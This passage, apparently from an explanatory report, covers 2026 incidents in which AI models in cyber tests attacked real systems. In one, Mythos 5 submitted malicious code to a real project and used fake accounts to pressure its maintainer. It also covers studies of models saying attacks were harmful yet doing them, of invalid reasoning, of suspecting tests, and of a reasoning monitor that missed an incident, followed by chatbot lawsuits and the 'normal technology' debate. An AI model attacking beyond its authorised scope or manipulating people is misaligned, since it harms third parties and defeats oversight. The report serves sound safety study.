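In each case, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the company that built the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic had also turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual in such tests. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no sign that they had pursued any goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

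In a separate incident, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine test, according to its *Incident Report*. This time the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

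AISI also accepted some of the blame. Cyber Daily reports that the exercise had no apparent solution because AISI had set it up incorrectly, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't told the models not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

The records firmly establish what the models did in these incidents, but the explanations are less certain. Anthropic, which trained the models, attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. METR agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

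### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

AISI's follow-up tested whether a model's words predict its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. During a long task, software replaces the older text in a model's input with a summary of the model's work so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

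They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of the model's commands, so none of them reached anyone's computer. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the scope of the test and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. After all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. A section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

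Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it gave the same answer as the others. A statement is evidence that a model is safe only if safe models are more likely to make it than dangerous ones, so a statement that both almost always make should hardly change anyone's estimate of a model's safety.

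The gap partly depended on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. They suspect that training in good conduct carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about the training that they would need to test this.

The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI programming tool, but a human programmer who uses such a tool would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument they found, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

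Anthropic had been misled in the same way. In July it reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about the model's beliefs from its statements alone. One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that no real system was involved.

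Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to find out how common such attacks were. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
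| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Opus 5.5 cited scope and harm, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their conduct than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its commands were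 fabricated.

A model's words still have some value as evidence. A written plan to attack someone is a good reason to stop a run, and the researchers needed the models' reasoning to analyse the incident. But a correct answer to a question about harm mainly shows that the model can answer such questions, so finding out what it will do requires observing it as it works.

### Lawsuits over chatbot conversations

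Harm from conversation is harder to establish than the break-ins, which left records that investigators could read, and most public claims about it are still allegations. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight US state attorneys general had sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

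A legal complaint states what one side hopes to prove. Chat records can show what the model wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger, and among more than a billion users of AI, some will come to harm whatever it says. Nobody could ethically run a trial that randomly assigned people to such conversations, so a court has to rely on the sequence of events, expert testimony and what the company knew.

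By contrast, the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did reach a finding against the airline, though about a much smaller loss.

The persuasion trials neither confirm nor refute the states' claims, because they tested short conversations about politics with adults, while the complaints describe people who may have been vulnerable. The main obstacle in the covert experiment was that the subject seldom came up, which isn't a problem when a person tells the chatbot about their own crisis.

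### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades as organisations learn to use it. They think the danger depends on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than on intelligence, and that people can give a system power or withhold it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

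Much of the evidence supports them. The covert persuasion experiment used models that were very persuasive in open conversation, but they had much less effect in ordinary use. In the laboratory, practical work limited what good advice could achieve. The petition results don't contradict their prediction about persuasion, since signing takes very little effort and most of the people who signed already agreed.

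The break-ins also depended on how people had set up the tests. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found in tests that the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents. The programmer Simon Willison found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, regards the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as containment failures that long-established security practices would have prevented.

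Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of AISI's simulated runs, and Opus 5 did so in 1%. Both models had the same environment and permissions, so deployment can't explain the gap. Some of it may reflect Opus 5's greater suspicion that it was in a test.

A weak model also could not have done what Mythos 5 did. Even with an open connection and no filters, GPT-2 would not have broken into anything. At a 2019 dinner where OpenAI discussed the possible dangers of GPT-2, Carlini argued that there were none. Carlini now says that this conclusion was right but the reasoning was wrong, and that GPT-2 was safe because it was too incompetent to do harm.

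The number of break-ins depends on how often a test is connected to the internet by mistake, how often the model then attacks a real system, and how often it succeeds. Suppose a company runs 10,000 cyber tests and mistakenly leaves the internet connected in 1% of them. If the model attacks a real system in 60% of the connected tests and succeeds in half of those, there would be 30 break-ins on average. Better checks that reduced the mistakes to 0.1% would lower that to 3. If the model instead attacked in only 1% of the connected tests, the average would be 0.5. A model that couldn't carry out an attack would cause none.

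Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give a good reason not to infer danger from intelligence alone, and they identify defences that work even when a model behaves badly. Their argument gives less reason to be confident that people will use those defences. In these cases, a leading AI developer, a specialist contractor and a government safety institute all made mistakes. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

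### Harm from incompetence

The same incidents are evidence that a system can do damage without being generally intelligent. Opus 4.7 was good enough at breaking into computers to steal a company's data, but it attacked that company because it had confused two similar names. The model recognised that the company was real and assumed without checking that it was a permitted target. When Anthropic replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better judgment would have made it safer. Mythos 5 also had great technical skill, but it made arguments about the maintainer that a careful beginner would have rejected.

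Carlini expects much of the harm from AI to come from systems whose owners give them work they can't do. Companies have a reason to do this even when a person would do the job better, because a model is cheap, works at any hour and doesn't complain. A person given a task beyond their ability will often ask for help, while a model may produce an answer anyway. Each mistake may be too small to attract attention, but if errors cost 300 million people about $3.30 each, they add up to about a billion dollars.

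Fluent language hides such mistakes and makes it easier to give a model the job. Carlini notes that companies already use AI models to screen job applicants and prospective tenants. A person the model wrongly rejects has no way to find out why.
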